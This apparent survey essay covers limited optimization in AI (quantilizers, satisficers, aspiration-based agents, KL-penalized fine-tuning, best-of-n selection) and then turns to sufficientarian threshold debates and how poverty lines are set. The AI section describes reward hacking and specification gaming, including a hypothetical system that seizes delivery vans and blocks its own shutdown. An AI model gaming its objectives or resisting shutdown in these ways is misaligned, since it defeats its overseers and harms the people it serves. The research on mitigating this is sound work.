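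*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes several programs that exploited mistakes in their stated goals. One scored highly in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed. Carey uses the term "specification gaming" for scoring well on the stated goal while doing badly on the designer's real one. Other researchers call it reward hacking.

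### Accepting anything above a threshold

The simplest limit is Simon's plain satisficing, in which a system accepts any action whose expected score reaches a threshold. Software that planned home-care visits and accepted any predicted rating of 4 or more could choose the sweets, just as the helpers could.

Raising the threshold wouldn't exclude the maximizer's action, because that action passes any threshold that some action can pass. A satisficer may be fairly safe if it considers ordinary actions first, but it behaves exactly like a maximizer if it considers the highest-scoring actions first.

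*New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points out a related problem. A satisficer might build a maximizer and let it do the work, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

A designer could instead cap the score itself, so that results beyond a target earn nothing extra. Suppose a program runs a kitchen that has to deliver 1,000 hot meals tomorrow. It scores 1 if it delivers at least 1,000 and 0 otherwise, and it maximizes its expected score. An ordinary plan succeeds with probability 0.99. The program could raise this to 0.999 by hiring a second kitchen, and to 0.999999 by also taking over every delivery van in the city and preventing anyone from switching it off. It would choose this last plan because, even though extra meals earn nothing, a higher probability of delivering 1,000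 still raises its expected score.

The cap fails here because it limits the number of meals, not the effort the system puts into making sure of them. The designer could subtract points for hiring kitchens and taking vans, but she would then have to foresee every harmful way of becoming more certain and set a penalty for each. If she could do that, she would have had little need for the cap. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 0.99 probability of success could choose the ordinary plan, but it could also take the vans, because a probability of 0.999999 also meets the threshold.

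### Choosing at random from the top of a trusted range

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, D, which is a trusted range of actions with a probability for each. D might describe what a competent person would do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions in D by their expected proxy score and keeps the top-scoring actions whose probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one at random, weighted by the probabilities in D.

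The quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a), which equals D(a) ÷ q for actions inside the top fraction and 0 for actions below it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

Suppose half of home-care visits are hurried, 40% include the exercises, 8% skip them and 2% rely on sweets. The table applies several values of q to the invented ratings and benefits from the first section.

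| q | Hurried | With exercises | Skipping exercises | Sweets | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the helpers) | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% | 3.70 | 5.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 4.29 | 7.28 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.66 | 4.40 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 4.90 | 2.00 |

At q = 0.5 the quantilizer does much better than the helpers it draws on, but at q = 0.1 it does worse, and at q = 0.02 it has become a maximizer. The ratings rise all the way down the table, so a manager who saw only the ratings couldn't tell where to stop lowering q.

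The quantilizer's main attraction is a limit on harm. It never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives a bound on the expected harm:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

So if q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. A harmful action with a one-in-a-million chance under D has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantilizer, however high its proxy score. A maximizer would take that action every time if it had the highest score. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, because the bound holds for every possible c.

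No strategy that obeys this limit has a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows and gives the rest none. The limit may also reduce the risk that the system builds a maximizer. If people in the same situation almost never build one, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do so either.

The random choice is essential. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed a similar agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), where some states report a false reward. Suppose that 100 states report a reward of at least 0.8 out of 1, and that at most five of these reports are false. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there gets an average true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, even if the five states with false reports give no true reward. An agent that goes to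 the state with the highest reported reward may choose one of those five and get 0. The guarantee can become much weaker if the agent can't stay in one state, because it then spends time travelling between good ones.

### What the base distribution has to be like

The bound allows a 0.1-quantilizer up to ten times the risk in its base distribution. If human helpers cause a serious fall on one visit in 50, the quantilizer could cause one on every fifth visit without breaking its guarantee. If they cause one on every tenth visit, the guarantee is worthless because it allows a fall on every visit.

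*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A randomly picked apple is very likely to be safe even though nobody has checked it. But the designer needs some estimate of how many apples are rotten, and the paper leaves open how to make that estimate or decide how much risk is acceptable.

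The base distribution must also contain actions worth taking. A quantilizer that draws on the plans of ordinary cancer researchers can produce a very good research plan. But if only one plan in a trillion would lead to a cure, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of choosing it on each attempt. The bound that keeps rare disasters unlikely also keeps rare successes unlikely, which accounts for much of the benefit lost by limiting optimization. MIRI acknowledged that limited optimization reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems.

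Taylor also identified a problem that arises when ordinary actions have large hidden effects. Suppose half of the actions in D have hidden harms of 1,000 and the other half have hidden benefits of 1,000. Copying D does no net harm on average. But the top tenth by proxy score might consist entirely of harmful actions, so a 0.1-quantilizer could do 1,000 units of harm every time. The bound on harm still holds, but it doesn't help here because it is based on D's average harm before benefits are subtracted, which is 500.

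The bound as stated covers a single choice, and a series of quantilized choices can multiply the risk. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions, assuming the costs are independent. It also gives an algorithm that finds the right policy and isn't fundamentally slower than ordinary optimization.

### Carey's theorems and experiments

Carey asked when a quantilizer outperforms a maximizer and an imitator that copies the base distribution. He split an action's true value into the proxy score U and a hidden part I, which covers everything the designer left out of the score. He assumed that I averages at least −k across the human demonstrations that make up the base distribution, reasoning that a good teacher who leaves something out of the score will still show it in the demonstrations.

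He then worked out which strategy has the best guarantee, meaning the best performance in the worst case these assumptions allow. In the table, c is a positive number, E_Q[U] is the quantilizer's average proxy score, and E_D[U] is the demonstrators' average proxy score.

| What the designer knows about the hidden part | Best strategy | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| It is never above c | Quantilizer, with a suitable q | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
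| It is never below −c | Maximizer or imitator, whichever has the better guarantee | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| It could be any size, good or bad | Imitator | E_D[U] − k |

The first row with c = 0 describes a proxy that may overestimate an action's value but never underestimates it. Suppose k is 2 and the demonstrators' average score is 50, so imitation guarantees 48. If q = 0.5 raises the average score to 60, the quantilizer guarantees 60 − 2/0.5 = 56. If q = 0.1 raises it to 70, the guarantee is 70 − 2/0.1 = 50. At q = 0.01, the penalty is 2/0.01 = 200, which exceeds any plausible gain in the score.

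In the second row, the loss from any mistake is limited, so the designer has less need for caution. She can take the best score and accept a loss of c, or copy the demonstrators and accept a loss of k. In the third row, the demonstrations might contain enormous hidden losses offset by equally enormous hidden gains. Any departure from the demonstrations could upset that balance, as in the example with effects of 1,000, so no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee.

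Carey's results also count against some popular ways of combining optimization with imitation. For example, an algorithm might choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations. If the actions are continuous, that exact action has zero probability in the base distribution, and nothing limits how bad it could be.

To see how quantilizers behave in practice, Carey altered three standard test environments so that the agents received a misleading score.

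| Environment | What the designer wants | Proxy score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish as fast as possible | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | Make a one-legged robot move forward without falling | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

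The demonstrations were 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Carey ranked them by proxy score and trained neural networks to copy the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. He compared these quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three environments. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, and only when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The paper's abstract says quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, which is true if the baseline is the maximizer.

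These results match the theory poorly. Video Pinball was the only environment with a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey notes that his networks only approximated true quantilizers, since they learned from a sample of the base distribution. The top 1% of the pinball demonstrations is also only about four games, which may be too few to learn pinball from. In Hopper, demonstrators who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so copying those who leaned furthest generally meant copying those who traveled far.

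A designer who has good demonstrations can expect a quantilizer to be much safer than a maximizer, but she can't assume it will be more useful than an imitator. Quantilizing helps when high scores indicate quality within the range of what people do, and when she has enough examples from the top of that range.

### Aiming at a target instead of the top

A plain satisficer's goal has only a lower limit, so overshooting it still counts as success. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues have designed agents whose goal, called an aspiration, has an upper limit as well. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) shows how such an agent can keep to its aspiration over a long series of steps.

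Suppose a food bank's software must deliver an expected total of 9 to 11 crates to a shelter in two trips. If it sends the small van first, it delivers 2 crates on that trip, and the second trip can bring the total to anywhere from 4 to 10. If it sends the large van first, it delivers 6 crates on that trip, and the second can bring the total to anywhere from 12 to 16.

The agent begins by picking a van freely, perhaps because the large one is safer on icy roads. The large van's totals are all too high, so the agent shifts the target of 9–11 upwards just far enough to fit, to 12–14. It then looks for a counteracting action with lower totals. The small van can't reach 11, so the agent shifts its target down to 8–10. To hit the original target on average, it sends the large van with probability p, where

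12p + 8(1 − p) = 9

This gives p = ¼. The upper limits also match, since ¼ × 14 + ¾ × 10 = 11. The agent therefore sends the large van with probability ¼ and the small van otherwise. After the trip, it subtracts the crates delivered from the range for the van it sent. This is 12–14 minus 6 for the large van and 8–10 minus 2 for the small van, so the target for the second trip is 6–8 crates in both cases. The agent repeats the procedure for that trip.

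The agent needs another rule for chance events, such as a possible road closure, because they affect the range of totals it can still reach. It moves the middle of its target to the same relative position in the new range, and shrinks the target if it no longer fits. This keeps the average total across all possible outcomes within the original limits.

An upper limit also deals with the kitchen example, in which the system aimed for 99.9999% certainty. If the target is a success rate between 95% and 99%, a policy that succeeds 99.9999% of the time falls outside it, as does one that succeeds half the time. The drawback is that the designer must deliberately accept at least a 1% chance that some people won't get their meals.

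Dima and colleagues also allow aspirations that cover several measures. A user might ask for ten oranges or apples in any mixture at no more than €1 each, or for at least a 95% chance of a good outcome and at most a 1% chance of a bad one. Like Simon's job seeker, the agent never has to combine these measures into a single score.

However, the guarantee applies only to averages. An agent with a target of 10 crates could deliver 20 half the time and none the other half. An agent can also meet its target in a bad way. If the home-care software aims for an average rating of 4.2, it can schedule visits with exercises, for a benefit of 8. But it can also mix sweets with hurried visits in a ratio of about 61 to 39, which gives the same average rating and an average benefit of only 2.4.

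Dima and colleagues therefore suggest using the agent's free choices to make it safer. It could favour actions that reduce the variation in the total, stay close to what people normally do, or avoid situations from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. Because these safety criteria are also proxies, the researchers advise against fully optimizing them and suggest that the agent choose at random, with a bias towards actions that do well on them.

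The method requires a complete model of the environment, including the probability of each outcome. With only one measure, the agent must also find the policies with the lowest and highest possible totals, the second of which is the policy a maximizer would follow. In more complex settings, an agent would have to learn these policies from experience. Dima and colleagues say that preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest this is viable, but those experiments are weak evidence about complicated tasks with many measures. Some of the safety measures would also require the agent to learn the probabilities of outcomes.

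### How developers limit optimization in practice

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) reviewed designs of this kind and said that most remained untested in frontier systems, the most capable models of the time. It argued that the benefits of satisficers and quantilizers would probably not justify their drawbacks, because they would weaken all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts.

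Myopic training with approval, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested on agents built from language models, limits how far ahead a system optimizes instead of how hard. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program learns to write easy tests if it is rewarded whenever the program passes. Under myopic training, its reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on what happens later. Instead, an overseer rewards it for tests that look useful. Farquhar and colleagues found that this could prevent the agent from learning to cheat over several steps. But the agent may also fail to learn good long-term plans unless the overseer recognizes and approves them.

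A limit that is closer to Taylor's idea is already common in the training of language models. A developer starts with a base model, trains a second model to predict which answers people will like, and then adjusts the first to score highly on the second. To stop it drifting too far, the developer subtracts a penalty:

average score − β × (distance from the base model)

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving an answer divided by the base model's. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to D(a) × e^(score ÷ β), where D is now the base model. A large β keeps the model close to its base, and as β approaches zero, the model becomes a maximizer.

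Like a quantilizer, this model can't produce an answer that the base model would never give, but its limit on rare answers is much looser. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty allows an answer to become up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely than under the base model. A one-in-a-million answer could then appear about once in 45 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 for a 0.1-quantilizer.

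*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example to which this formula applies. A base model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true quality of the three is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores on a flawed measure are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The base model's average quality is 0.74. Under the penalty, the average rises to 0.86 when β is 0.03, because the model mostly gives the best answer. It falls to 0.78 when β is 0.01, and to 0.4 when β is 0.001, where the model nearly always gives the strange answer.

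A little optimization is often better than none. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version of this for suitably chosen proxies, but it isn't true of every proxy. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a small worked model starts with a true reward of 0.31. As optimization against one proxy gets stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. Against another proxy, the true reward falls from the start, because a bad answer with a high score is already easy to reach from the starting point. Even a tightly limited adjustment lowers the true reward to 0.04, while the proxy score is 0.87.

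Developers can also limit optimization without further training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single attempt, so n corresponds to 1/q. In the home-care example, choosing the best-rated of four random visits raises the average benefit from 5.14 to 6.42, but choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 2.40. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where true reward starts to fall the "hacking threshold". It compares ordinary best-of-n with softer versions, including one that chooses randomly among the n answers with a bias towards high scores.

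Adding a safety threshold to best-of-n doesn't necessarily help, because the program still maximizes among the answers that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulated a model whose answers were safe 39% of the time, unsafe but passed by the safety check 1% of the time, and unsafe and rejected 60% of the time. The quality score tended to overrate the unsafe answers that passed, sometimes by a lot. With a single attempt, about 2.3% of accepted answers were unsafe. When the program chose the highest-scoring accepted answer from 8,192 attempts, its choice was unsafe 99.96% of the time. Picking at random from the accepted answers would keep the rate at about one in 40, regardless of the number of attempts.

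Other recent work applies thresholds during training. A developer can keep only the attempts that score above some level and train the model to copy them, much as Carey's quantilizers copied the best demonstrations. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) compares selecting attempts by a proxy with selecting them by the true measure of success. At any step, the true improvement from copying the proxy's successes equals the improvement from copying real successes multiplied by two numbers. The first is the correlation between how the proxy and the true measure rate the available actions. The second reflects how much more strongly the choice of action affects the proxy than the true measure. If the correlation is 0.8 and the second number is 1.5, the proxy gives 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the improvement. Using a stricter threshold as the proxy can therefore speed up learning even though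 it tracks true success less closely. If the correlation is negative, however, copying the proxy's successes makes the model worse.

DeepMind's concern about reduced performance applies less when the threshold limits only a safety score and the system can still do its main task as well as possible. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's reasoning only until its safety score reaches a set level. To check whether a higher score would be better, the researchers had a model write 20 responses to each prompt and scored them with an automatic safety rater. The share of safe responses rose sharply as scores approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%. A higher threshold would therefore have improved safety little, and the researchers feared that it would make the model overcautious and worse at reasoning.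 About one in ten responses that passed the threshold was still unsafe, so a better rater would have helped more than a higher threshold.

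## Whether a threshold of enough can be set without being arbitrary

Sufficientarians can't use an experiment to check where they set the threshold of enough for a human life, the way the researchers who steered a model's reasoning could test their safety threshold. If a sufficientarian sets the threshold at 60 on a scale of 100, a critic can ask why she didn't choose 55 or 65.

Critics who call the line arbitrary may have any of three complaints in mind:

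- Location: no fact about people picks out one level as enough.
- The jump: a tiny difference in well-being across the line leads to a large difference in treatment.
- The dilemma: a low line neglects people who are just above it, while a high line never stops making demands on everyone else.

Richard Arneson objects that the placement of any threshold seems arbitrary. Well-being comes in degrees, and he can't see how anyone could single out a level of it as enough, "not even a broad thick line". He and Paula Casal also object to the sudden change in priority at the threshold. Casal finds it strange that people who reach it should go from absolute priority to none. Suppose the threshold is at 60, one person is at 59 and another is at 90. The first has absolute priority, but she loses all of it if her life improves by a single point, even though the gap between them has only shrunk from 31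 points to 30.

Casal also argued that if enough means having one's basic needs met, it is easy to see why people must reach the threshold, but hard to see why the gap between a person who has barely enough and a billionaire should not matter. Hiebert (2015), in *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, sets the threshold at 100 and imagines a choice between raising a tycoon from 5,000 to 5,500 and raising someone else from 101 to 600. A sufficientarian who maximizes above the threshold must help the tycoon, because he would gain 500 and the other person only 499.

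She could avoid this result by raising the line, as Crisp suggests sufficientarians should do when critics produce such cases. Benbaji replies in *Sufficiency or Priority?* that this doesn't help anyone who gives absolute priority to people below the line. With a high line, a small benefit to one person who is already doing well would outweigh large benefits to many people who are doing slightly better.

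Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, points out that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will keep pushing people below even a low threshold. If small benefits to everyone else count for nothing by comparison, a society must spend all its spare money on preventing or relieving these misfortunes, and nobody may keep much more than enough.

### What the line could rest on

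Harry Frankfurt sets the threshold at actual or reasonable contentment with the money one has, which Timmer treats as two different standards. Researchers could find out whether a person is content by asking her, but whether she should be content is a question about what people owe one another. In *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, Chung (2016) reads Frankfurt as setting the threshold at reasonable contentment.

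Actual contentment is a poor guide to what is enough, since a cheerful person may be content with very little and a greedy person may never be content. Reasonable contentment avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable, so most of the critic's question remains unanswered. A contentment standard also sets the threshold rather high. Axelsen and Nielsen's *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* accepts that a contented person has a weaker claim to more, but questions whether it is critically important that nobody be discontented.

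Crisp set the threshold at the point where an impartial spectator stops feeling compassion. He considered basing it on needs instead, but thought this would set it too low. In a society where most people are very wealthy and a poor minority have all their needs met, he believed compassion would still favour giving the minority some of the wealth, even if they spent it on things they didn't need. To test how high the threshold might be, he imagined a universe containing trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. His intuition was that about eighty years of high-quality life on this planet would still be enough for any being.

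It isn't clear whether the spectator should look at a whole life or at the present moment. Crisp supposes that Rich, who is usually at level 100, has a headache that puts him at 10 today, while Poor is always at 10. A compassionate spectator would give a spare cinema ticket to Poor. But if Rich is dying painfully at level 5 and Poor is at 30, the spectator would buy Rich pain relief, even though Rich's life as a whole has been far better. Crisp concludes that both measures matter, so a person can have enough by one and too little by the other.

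Benbaji objects that the compassion test is circular. Crisp sets aside some of the spectator's concern as mere benevolence, and says that the compassion he has in mind tracks claims that are just. A prioritarian could equally say that true compassion ends only when a life is perfect. To show that she is wrong, Crisp would need an independent account of which claims are just, but the compassion test was supposed to provide that account.

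Martha Nussbaum bases her threshold on human dignity. She lists ten central capabilities, things people are really able to do and be, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. A person meets the threshold only if she has an adequate level of every capability, so a rich man with no political freedom doesn't have enough. Eating merely to survive also falls short, because Nussbaum doesn't consider it compatible with dignity. This gives a benefactor a more definite standard than contentment, but "adequate" is still imprecise. An hour of play a week may be too little and ten hours plenty, but dignity doesn't obviously settle whether three are enough. Timmer adds that because Nussbaum thinks the capabilities have no common measure, a benefactor can't use her theory to decide whom to help first when two people lack different ones.

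Elizabeth Anderson bases the threshold on equal citizenship. A person has enough if she can take part in a democratic society as an equal, which requires, among other things, some education and freedom from domination. This gives the threshold a purpose, and people can investigate what serves it, such as how well someone must read to follow an election. But equal citizenship is a better guide to how much schooling is enough than to how much help someone should get with loneliness or a sore hip, which may not affect a person's standing as a citizen.

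Freedom from pressing need is the most urgent of these grounds, and taken alone it sets the lowest line. Freedom from duress, which Axelsen and Nielsen defend in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* (2015), sets a higher one because it rules out significant pressure in any central area of life. Their later paper distinguishes between people's physical needs, their interests in thinking and choosing for themselves, and their interests as members of a community. What counts as enough differs among the three. A person can be well nourished even if others eat more, but one vote is not enough if others have two. Their account addresses many of the inequalities that a low line neglects, though "central" and "significant" still leave room for dispute about where duress begins.

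Each of these proposals gives a reason to set the threshold within a certain range, but none gives a precise level. Hiebert reviews the main attempts and similarly concludes that no threshold so far is both principled and specific enough. She still thinks thresholds are useful to policy makers as measurable targets.

### Whether a vague line is good enough

Timmer argues that the objection that any particular threshold is arbitrary often rests on a fallacy. Day and night are different even though no particular moment separates them. Similarly, some people clearly have enough and others clearly don't, even if nobody can name the point where one group ends. In doubtful cases, a benefactor could treat the person as having too little, or require proof from anyone who claims the person has enough.

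This is a good reply to the complaint about where the threshold lies, but it makes the jump in priority there harder to defend. Dusk is gradual, so a driver has no reason to pick one exact second to switch her headlights from off to full beam. If having enough is vague in the same way, a benefactor has no reason to switch from giving people absolute priority to giving them none at any exact level of well-being.

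Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, builds the vagueness into the rule by replacing the line with an interval. One outcome is better than another only if fewer people fall below the line wherever in the interval it is drawn. The charity is choosing between plan W, which leaves its four people at 6, 8, 9 and 14, and plan X, which leaves them at 2, 10, 10 and 14. If the interval runs from 9 to 10, X is better because it leaves fewer people below the line wherever it is drawn. If the interval runs from 6 to 10, W does better by a line at 6 and X does better by a line at 10, so neither plan is better than the other. The rule avoids an arbitrary choice of line, but it gives the charity no answer when the ranking depends on where the line is drawn.

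A different reply is that some conditions can be fully met. Timmer argues that once a person is free from deprivation, calling her extremely free from it makes no relevant difference. If so, the threshold has a definite location, because one reason for helping her ends there. But that reason may already be weak before she reaches the threshold. A person whose only remaining deprivation is a slightly damp bedroom isn't yet free from deprivation, and it is hard to believe that drying out her bedroom outweighs every benefit to people in dry ones.

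Timmer prefers the reply that people can settle the threshold politically. If a fair democratic procedure sets it at T, citizens have a reason to use T instead of T − 1, as long as they can later challenge the decision. The procedure gives officials a number to use, much as a vote can settle a speed limit. But it can't make a one-point difference in well-being important, so it doesn't support absolute priority.

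Timmer's reply to the objection about the jump is that many critics face the same problem. John Rawls gave basic liberties absolute priority over equal opportunity, so a person in Rawls's society also goes from having absolute priority to having none once her liberties are secure. This is a fair answer to followers of Rawls, but Timmer concedes that it doesn't work against prioritarians, or against utilitarians who care only about a single measure of well-being.

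### More lines, or a gentler slope

Benbaji replaces the single threshold with at least three. The lowest is the personhood threshold, below which someone has lost the mental capacities that make her a person. The next separates pain from its absence, and he links it to poverty. The highest is the luxury threshold, above which any small benefit is a luxury. The more of these thresholds someone is below, the more a benefit to her matters, but being below any of them doesn't give her absolute priority.

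Benbaji defends the lowest line with an example that places it just below −30. Without help, X will fall from −30 to −31 and cease to be a person. The resources needed to prevent this could instead raise Y from −25 to −20. Benbaji thinks helping X is more urgent, even though Y would gain five times as much. He thinks this urgency would disappear if X's personhood were safe. Similarly, he thinks using a pill to spare one person a pain worth −1 may matter more than using it to give someone else a pleasure worth 10.

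A utilitarian can object that if preventing the pain matters more, it should have a larger number on the scale. Benbaji admits that the utilitarian could redescribe the case this way, but finds it more natural to say that pain has extra moral weight. His argument is most convincing for personhood, where something important seems to be lost at the line, and least convincing for luxury, since people disagree about which pleasures are luxuries.

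Having several lines is a good answer to the dilemma. A benefactor can treat shortfalls below the lowest line as very urgent and still give someone who is merely comfortable some priority over a billionaire. The jumps in priority at the lines are also smaller than under absolute priority. But the objection that a line's location is arbitrary now applies to each line.

According to Hickey's *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (2023), Robert Huseby uses two thresholds. One marks what it is especially important for people to have, and the other, which may be much higher, marks where claims of justice end. *How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields 2025) similarly distinguishes the bounds of justice, which determine whose claims count, from its demands, which settle conflicts between those claims. Much of the dilemma comes from using one threshold for both purposes. However, Huseby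 also gives everyone below the higher threshold absolute priority over everyone above it, which revives Benbaji's objection to a high threshold.

The jump disappears if priority fades gradually. Suppose the weight given to a benefit falls at a constant rate from 2 for someone at 0 to 1 for someone at 60, and stays at 1 above that. A benefit to someone at 59 then has a weight of about 1.02. Moving the line to 61 would raise that to only about 1.03, so it hardly matters whether the benefactor has put the line in exactly the right place. The dilemma is also milder, because a high line no longer gives people just below it a claim that overrides everyone else's.

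The drawback is that the view becomes hard to distinguish from prioritarianism. Benbaji calls it a version of the priority view in which priority reaches zero before life is perfect. Huseby (2017) reports Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts in the weight of reasons, and that Liam Shields's theory, which has only one shift, is a minimal form of it. Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, objects that Shields doesn't give a satisfactory reason for having a shift at all.

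Prioritarians also make an unproved choice, since nothing shows that their curve should be a square root rather than a logarithm. Hiebert thinks sufficientarians still have more to explain, because they must say why the pattern of priority changes at all and why it changes at that point. She is right if people below the threshold get absolute priority, because moving the threshold by one point can then turn an overriding claim into an ordinary one, whereas two similar curves give similar weights to every benefit. If priority fades gradually instead, the charge of arbitrariness has little more force against the threshold than against the prioritarian's curve.

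### Adding an upper limit

Some philosophers would add an upper threshold. Ingrid Robeyns introduced limitarianism, which limits how much wealth a person may have but not how happy they may be. She places the limit at what a person needs for a flourishing life, and proposes it for a world like ours, in which many people have too little.

Hickey argues that sufficientarians should adopt an upper limit, which would let them object to some inequalities among people who have enough without objecting to all of them. If an income of $15,000 is just enough, for example, a gap between $60,000 and $65,000 might not matter, but a gap between $15,000 and $1,000,000 would. He also observes that sufficientarians usually discuss what people should receive and neglect who should provide it. An upper limit identifies who should pay first.

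He suggests, more tentatively, that scarcity already commits sufficientarians to some limit. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody can have more than 12, because the other nine need 18. But with 300 units, one person could have 282 by the same reasoning. The argument shows that people may not take what others need in order to have enough, but it doesn't show that anyone can have too much.

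An upper limit helps most with the dilemma, because it addresses the gap between the billionaire and the person with barely enough. If only people above the limit have to pay, those between the two lines know that their duty ends somewhere. Widerquist's accidents could still use up all the money above the limit, and someone would then have to decide whether to ask the people in the middle for more. The limit doesn't help decide where to set the threshold. Hickey says that sufficientarians who already accept one line add little difficulty to their view by accepting another, but a critic who doubts that anyone can say how much is enough will have the same doubt about how much is too much.

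## Poverty lines, minimum incomes and basic needs as working thresholds

Statisticians who count the poor and officials who decide which pensioners get help with their rent need exact thresholds, even though philosophers haven't agreed on how much is enough. Different methods produce very different amounts. The World Bank's best-known poverty line is $3 a day, while groups of the British public recently agreed on a minimum budget for a single adult that comes to £483 a week, including rent.

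### Three dollars a day

The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries and tracks global poverty, doesn't work out for itself what a person needs. It starts from the poverty lines of poor countries. Their statisticians typically price a basket of the food people there actually eat, then add an estimate for other necessities. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) describes how its staff turn these national lines into a global one:

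1. They take the 23 countries that counted as low-income when they last set a national line.
2. They convert each line into international dollars, using purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates that adjust for differences in prices between countries.
3. They find the median, which is $3.04 a day. This is Burkina Faso's line for 2022.
4. They round it to the nearest 10 cents, which gives $3.00.

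The first version of the international poverty line dates from 1990, when researchers noticed that the national lines of six very poor countries were all worth about $1 a day. Until June 2025 the international line was $2.15, the median of 28 countries' national lines at 2017 prices.

New price data alone would have raised the international poverty line to about $2.50. The other 50 cents of the increase to $3.00 came largely from countries revising their own lines, often after improving their surveys. If interviewers start asking about food eaten outside the home, they record more consumption even though nobody is eating more. The national line comes from the same surveys, so it rises too.

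The update raised the estimate of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. The estimate for sub-Saharan Africa rose by 111 million, while the one for South Asia fell by 45 million. India's new survey asked about perishable food over the past week instead of the past month, a method that finds more consumption. Our World in Data (2025) pointed out that the extra 125 million people didn't mean the world had become poorer. The revision even made past progress look faster, because it raised the 1990 poverty rate by 6 percentage points and the 2022 rate by only 1.5.

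In September 2025, the World Bank raised its estimate of the share of the world in extreme poverty in 2024 from 10.0% to 10.3% (World Bank, 2025), and six months later it raised the estimate to 10.4% (World Bank, 2026). Its *Poverty* page now puts the figure for 2026 at 811 million people, about one in ten, and reports a projection that the number will be higher in 2030 than today unless growth per person improves.

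The World Bank calls its poverty line of $3 a day "an extremely low bar". It also publishes two higher lines, $4.20 and $8.30, which are typical of the national lines in lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. About 3.7 billion people were below the $8.30 line in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025). Someone living on $5 a day is above two of these lines and well below the third.

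These lines are for comparing countries and years. The Bank recommends using a country's own line to decide whom to help within it. Rounding away 4 cents does little damage to a comparison if everyone uses the same figure, but a family that misses an eligibility cutoff because of the rounding might lose a great deal.

### Three times the food budget

The official American poverty line is based on calculations that Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, made in 1963–64. She started with the cost of the government's "economy" food plan, the cheapest of four according to *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher 1997). To estimate the cost of all of a family's needs, she multiplied this figure by three, because a 1955 survey had found that the average family spent a third of its income on food.

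For a non-farm family of two adults and two children, this gave $3,165 a year, including $1,055 for food, or about 72 cents per person per day. The American Prospect's *Making Poor Count* (1994) reports that the less stringent "low-cost" food plan would have given $3,995, or 26% more. Orshansky's survey supplied the multiplier but did not determine which diet to use.

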